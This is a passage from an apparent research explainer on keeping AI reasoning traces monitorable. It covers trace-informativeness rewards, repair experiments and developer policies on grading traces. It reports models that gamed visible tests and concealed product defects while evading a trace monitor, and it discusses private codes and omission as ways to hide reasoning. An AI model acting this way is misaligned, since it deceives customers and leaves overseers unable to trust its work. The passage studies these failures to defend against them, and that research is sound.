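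There is little evidence for splitting reasoning and answering between two models. The footnote in the post about the number 5 reports that separate models helped reduce spillover from penalizing a phrase, which is a much simpler case than hiding a shortcut. The developer also has to train and run two models, and a capable answering model might solve the problem without using the trace. A weaker answering model would depend on the trace more, but would probably make more mistakes using it.

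Kokotajlo also asks what would happen if another model, a paraphraser, reworded the trace. A comment on the post describes one that would reword each sentence as the reasoning model writes it and replace any ambiguous or nonsensical sentence with a placeholder. If the answering model saw only the reworded text, a code that depended on exact words would stop working. But a paraphraser can't restore what the reasoning model left out, and omission is what the experiments with output penalties have produced.

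### Rewarding traces that predict the output

All these measures try to shield the trace from harmful pressure. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues deliberately apply pressure in the opposite direction by adding a stage after ordinary training that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. The stage uses no monitor, and the researchers don't label any behavior as good or bad.

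The quantity they try to increase is the conditional mutual information between trace and output. It measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, for someone who has already read the question:

I(output; trace | question) = E[log π(output | question, trace) − log π(output | question)]

The last term is hard to compute because it covers every trace the model might have written. The researchers estimate it from a group of attempts at the same question. For each output, they calculate its probability after each trace in the group and average the results. The reward is the log-probability of the output after its own trace, minus the log of that average, divided by the length of the output.

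Suppose the model writes five traces for the child's worksheet, four candid and one silent. Treat the output as a single choice between disclosing the printed answer and not disclosing it. As before, the model discloses it 90% of the time after a candid trace and 20% of the time after a silent one. Averaged over the five traces, disclosure has a probability of 0.76. The rewards are

candid trace, output discloses: log(0.90 / 0.76) = 0.17

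candid trace, output doesn't: log(0.10 / 0.24) = −0.88

silent trace, output doesn't: log(0.80 / 0.24) = 1.20

silent trace, output discloses: log(0.20 / 0.76) = −1.34

So this reward favours a trace that fits its own output better than the group's other traces do, whether or not it is candid. The silent trace can score highest because it is unusual. The researchers limit this by capping rewards at the 75th percentile of each group, so that training mainly discourages the least informative traces. If all four candid traces led to disclosure, the cap would lower the silent trace's reward to 0.17, the same as theirs, and the group would have no effect on the traces.

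The −0.88 shows a conflict with another measure, applying a disclosure penalty only to the output tokens. A developer who does this wants candid traces followed by discreet outputs, but this reward initially penalizes that combination. Once outputs are equally discreet after every trace, all the rewards are zero. They are also zero if the output is always just "12", whether or not the traces mention the printed answer. The method preserves information about what the model will output, but not necessarily about why it produces that output.

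A model could also earn the reward by inventing a private code, since a meaningless word that always precedes "12" is very informative about the output. To discourage this, the researchers penalize the model if its outputs after a given trace differ too much from what the starting model would have written after the same trace. They apply this penalty only to the output tokens and the reward for informativeness only to the trace tokens.

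### Recovery in three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues first damaged the traces of three models in different ways, then tried to repair them.

Training gpt-oss-120b to keep its responses short made its reasoning traces worse. A language model scored the traces for legibility and coverage, and the average on difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. A repair stage recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME mathematics problems, which the repair stage hadn't used, it recovered 24% of the loss in trace score. Accuracy on AIME fell from 78% to 59% during compression and rose to 64% after the repair.

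The other two models misbehaved and concealed it. Under pressure from a monitor that read its trace, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A second copy of gpt-oss-120b was trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed what it was doing. The last column is the share of attempts in which the model misbehaved and the monitor missed it, calculated from the other two columns.

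| Model | Misbehavior | Caught by the monitor | Misbehavior missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before repair | 86% | 1% | 85% |
| Qwen, after repair | 27% | 37% | 17% |
| gpt-oss, before repair | 56% | 40% | 34% |
| gpt-oss, after repair | 25% | 93% | 2% |

These improvements are large, and much of the change is in the models' behavior. The repaired Qwen passed the hidden tests 49% of the time, up from 11%. The researchers combined traces from one version with code-writing from the other and found that the gain came mainly from new traces that the damaged model would also have turned into correct code. Anwar and colleagues call this *replacement*. In *revelation*, the model behaves as before but writes openly about it. The remaining misbehavior also became easier to detect, which is consistent with revelation.

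Longer traces don't explain the repair of Qwen. A copy of Qwen rewarded for length alone produced traces just as long, but the monitor caught only 4% of its hacks. Length did matter for the compressed model, where simply rewarding longer traces was a competitive method. Deleting the parts of a trace that merely copied the final answer hardly changed the results.

The penalty on drifting outputs has a drawback. Without it, the monitor caught 55% of Qwen's remaining hacks but wrongly flagged 20% of the honest attempts, up from 4%. On g-mean², the version without the penalty would score about 0.44 and the full method about 0.36, but the full method raises fewer false alarms and produces more than twice as much working code. For the model that hid product defects, the version without the penalty disclosed every defect, so the best setting probably depends on the task.

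The method can also improve undamaged traces. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Anwar and colleagues had a monitor read part of a trace and predict whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 64% to 75%, although the traces got shorter.

None of the three models had become less candid through a penalty on outputs alone, so the method's effect on spillover is still unknown. The small models that Mitrani and colleagues trained would be an obvious test. But if such a model always takes the leaked answer, its output can be predicted from the prompt, and the reward may have little information to recover. The method also needs extra computation because it scores every output after every trace in the group, which means 64 scores for a group of eight. The researchers expect this to be a bigger obstacle for agents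 that act over many steps.

### Does rewarding the trace invite manipulation?

The main objection to the method is that any reward on the trace encourages the model to shape it. A model might learn to write traces that look informative while keeping the ability to conceal things when it matters. Anwar and colleagues list avoiding this as a requirement but concede that no training objective can guarantee it. They argue that because the reward never involves a monitor, training doesn't push the model to evade a particular one, and that the penalty on drifting outputs discourages private codes.

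They also ran part of CoTControl on the compressed model, and adjusted the scores for trace length using an average relationship from earlier work.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Instructions followed | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Compressed | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Repaired, tighter limit on drift | 8.2% | 6.0% |
| Repaired, looser limit on drift | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The researchers conclude that the repair didn't meaningfully increase control. That conclusion is fair, although the rise from 6.1% to 7.0% is about two standard errors and might be real.

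More surprisingly, compression training nearly doubled the adjusted score, although it rewarded correct answers and penalized long responses without rewarding the model for following instructions about its reasoning. The length adjustment may not suit this model, so some of the rise could be an artefact. Still, the result is another hint that training for something else can increase control over the trace.

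*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a more general way to judge rewards on the trace. It divides the total reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the trace, and classifies the two as aligned, in conflict or unrelated. It predicts that conflict makes traces harder to monitor. Rewarding a model for using a leaked answer while penalizing its trace for mentioning the leak is a clear conflict. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language is closer to unrelated, though it reduced performance somewhat.

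The repair stage has no task reward, so the reward on the trace has nothing to conflict with. This also fits Kokotajlo's suggested rule of thumb that rewarding the reasoning and rewarding the outcome are each fine alone but shouldn't be mixed. A commenter objects that rewarding the reasoning isn't safe even alone, because a model could use one step to set up an easier reward at a later one. A harder problem arises if a developer repairs the traces and then resumes training with a penalty on what outputs disclose, because selection and shared weights then start to affect the trace again. Anwar and colleagues say that how well the gains survive continued training still needs study.

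### Developers' policies on grading traces

Developers' public positions have moved towards leaving traces ungraded, with exceptions that are sometimes deliberate and sometimes accidental.

| Date | Developer or group | Position or practice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek | Graded R1's traces for language, and with the summary for harmlessness | Helpfulness graded on the summary alone |
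| March 2025 | OpenAI | Recommended against training traces to look nice | Might grade part of a trace |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | Said it was continuing not to train on traces | Exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes by accident |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Described the trace as a private space | Graded traces in training GPT-5.4 Thinking by accident |
| Undated | Frontier Model Forum | Prefer not to train traces to look nice, all else equal | Process supervision, if research favours it |

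OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains the private space by saying that reinforcement learning teaches a model that it can think whatever it wants there without punishment. This is only partly true, because a low score for an output also penalizes the trace that led to it.

Anthropic's stated policy was similar, but less depended on it. Redwood Research points out that the company's risk report didn't rely much on readable traces, so preserving them wasn't a top priority. Redwood doesn't regard the accidents as typical of how carefully Anthropic carries out its safety work.

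The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, sets out the broadest norms in its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and use them when choosing algorithms, data and architectures. For example, a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its traces much harder to read. The brief leaves room for process supervision, which rewards the steps of reasoning, if research shows that its safety benefits outweigh the damage to monitoring. These recommendations don't bind any company, and neither do those in the position paper by Korbak and colleagues.

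The Forum declines to recommend showing traces to the public, because developers might then feel pressure to sanitize them. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, one commenter argues for showing traces to users, with a few exceptions. In another comment, a user who couldn't work out why OpenAI's o3-mini kept failing at one part of a task describes switching to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seeing from its traces that the model needed more room to reason. If enough customers value seeing traces, companies have a commercial reason to keep them readable.

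Competition, however, could push developers away from readable traces. Another comment in that discussion predicted that researchers would improve performance by letting models reason in something other than text, and that companies would then have to give up readable traces, fall behind, or agree to keep them. The Forum's brief recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written traces for long chains of reasoning, at least until other methods give as much insight into a model. GPT-6 Astra, from one of the Forum's founders, reportedly already uses a little recurrent depth.
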